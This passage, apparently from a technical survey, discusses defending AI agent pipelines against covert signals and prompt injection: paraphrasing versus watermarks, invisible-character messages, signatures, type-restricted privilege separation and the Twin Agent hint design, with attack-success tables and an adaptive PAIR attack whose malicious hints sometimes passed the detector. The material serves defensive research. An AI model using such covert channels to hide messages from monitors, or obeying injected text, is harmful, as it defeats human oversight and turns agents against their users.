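| 200 words, original | 140 | 100 | 5.7 |
| 200 words, paraphrased | 108 | 100 | 1.1 |
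| 2,000 words, paraphrased | 1,080 | 1,000 | 3.6 |

Paraphrasing makes the watermark practically undetectable in the short text but leaves a detectable trace in the long one. A covert signal embedded with the same method would leave the same trace, so a developer cannot tune the paraphraser to remove covert signals while preserving watermarks. *DeBERTa-ConPara* cites 2024 research in which paraphrasing substantially weakened watermarks.

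Unicode cleaning affects a different kind of mark, one made of invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) uses these marks to help establish whether someone trained a model on particular documents. Of the 235 control and format characters tested, 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. Deleting format characters would remove many of these marks, just as it destroyed the invisible messages in Dimgba and Williams's test. The messages hidden in the choice of likely tokens survived, and a green-list watermark also relies on token choice. A developer who only normalizes characters can therefore keep that kind of watermark, but covert messages hidden in token choices will remain too.

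One way to reduce the conflict is to check for a watermark before the transformation and store the result with the cleaned text. Another is to have the paraphraser add its own watermark, although this would identify the paraphraser and not the original author.

Metere uses digital signatures for images and audio. The pipeline scrambles every outgoing file unless it carries a valid signature from a producer that an auditor approved when the system started. This avoids the need to detect suspicious files, but an attacker who steals a producer's key can send anything unscrambled. Signatures can also work for text if the sender signs the canonical form. Applying the same normalizer C again doesn't change the signed text, since C(C(x)) = C(x), so the signature stays valid. Paraphrasing would invalidate it, so a pipeline that paraphrases has to sign the text afterwards.

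### Reducing text to a number or a choice

The strictest transformation discards the text and keeps only a value of a fixed type. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into two parts. The quarantined part reads untrusted text but cannot act. It can pass only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote to the privileged part, which acts. Any two texts that produce the same value become equivalent. This stretches the idea of a canonical form, since the number 7 can replace a product review only if the program needs just a rating.

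A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. A choice among eight options carries up to 3 bits, so a sender would need at least 43 such choices to pass on a 128-bit key. Jacob and colleagues tested three agents, the first two using GPT-4o and the third using GPT-5.2. The capacities in the table follow from the published fields and, for the third agent, an assumed 2,048 files of 1,000 lines each.

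| Agent | What the privileged part receives | Most it can carry | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 6.9 bits per review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | Times from a list of 63 one-hour slots | 6.0 bits per slot | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | File number, line numbers and one of eight roles for each region of code | about 33 bits per region | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

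The defence did not reduce the first two agents' performance, because they needed only a rating or a time slot from the text. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary-language explanations in bug reports, which often matter for the repair. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable set of fields, and each new kind of task would need its own set.

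Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot contain an instruction. This is true only if the privileged part of the system does not decode the number into text. Ten regions of code at 33 bits each give 330 bits, enough for about 41 characters of ordinary text, and a whole number without an upper limit could encode a book. They cap the length of lists to prevent such decoding, and the same reasoning supports a cap on the size of numbers.

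Fixed types also don't stop false information, as Jacob and colleagues acknowledge. A fake review can earn a score of 10 without containing any instruction. The shopping agent limits the harm by using the median score. If five honest reviews score 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, adding a 10 moves the median only from 4 to 4.5, but a seller who posts a hundred fake reviews would still succeed.

### Short hints instead of fixed types

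*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a later design, recovers most of the lost usefulness by letting a little free text through. One agent reads the untrusted text and sends short hints to a second agent that does the work. The first agent can see what the second has done so far, so it needs to send only what is missing for the next step. A detector checks each hint, and the program blocks or shortens any that exceed the length limit. A 100-character hint in plain ASCII can carry up to 657 bits, far more than a choice from a list, but Hu and colleagues expect attacks on strong models to need longer texts.

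| Test and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | No communication between the agents | 0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hints of up to 200 characters | 62.9% | 0.1% |

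In AgentDojo, completion of tasks in the messaging program Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a drop that isn't visible in the average. The bug-fixing results can't be compared directly with those for fixed types because the two studies used different agents and sets of bugs. With hints of up to 100 characters, the design cost about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

In a smaller test, raising the limit from 50 to 200 characters increased both the number of bugs fixed and the success of attacks. Hu and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack against the 100-character version. They used PAIR to write malicious hints and added an instruction to the bug report to copy them word for word, which the first agent always followed. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the second agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks.

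When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded, and they concluded that the failures were random. This is weak reassurance, because if every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, all 55 would still fail about 7% of the time. With that 4.7% success rate, an attacker who filed 20 malicious bug reports would have roughly a 62% chance that at least one would work.
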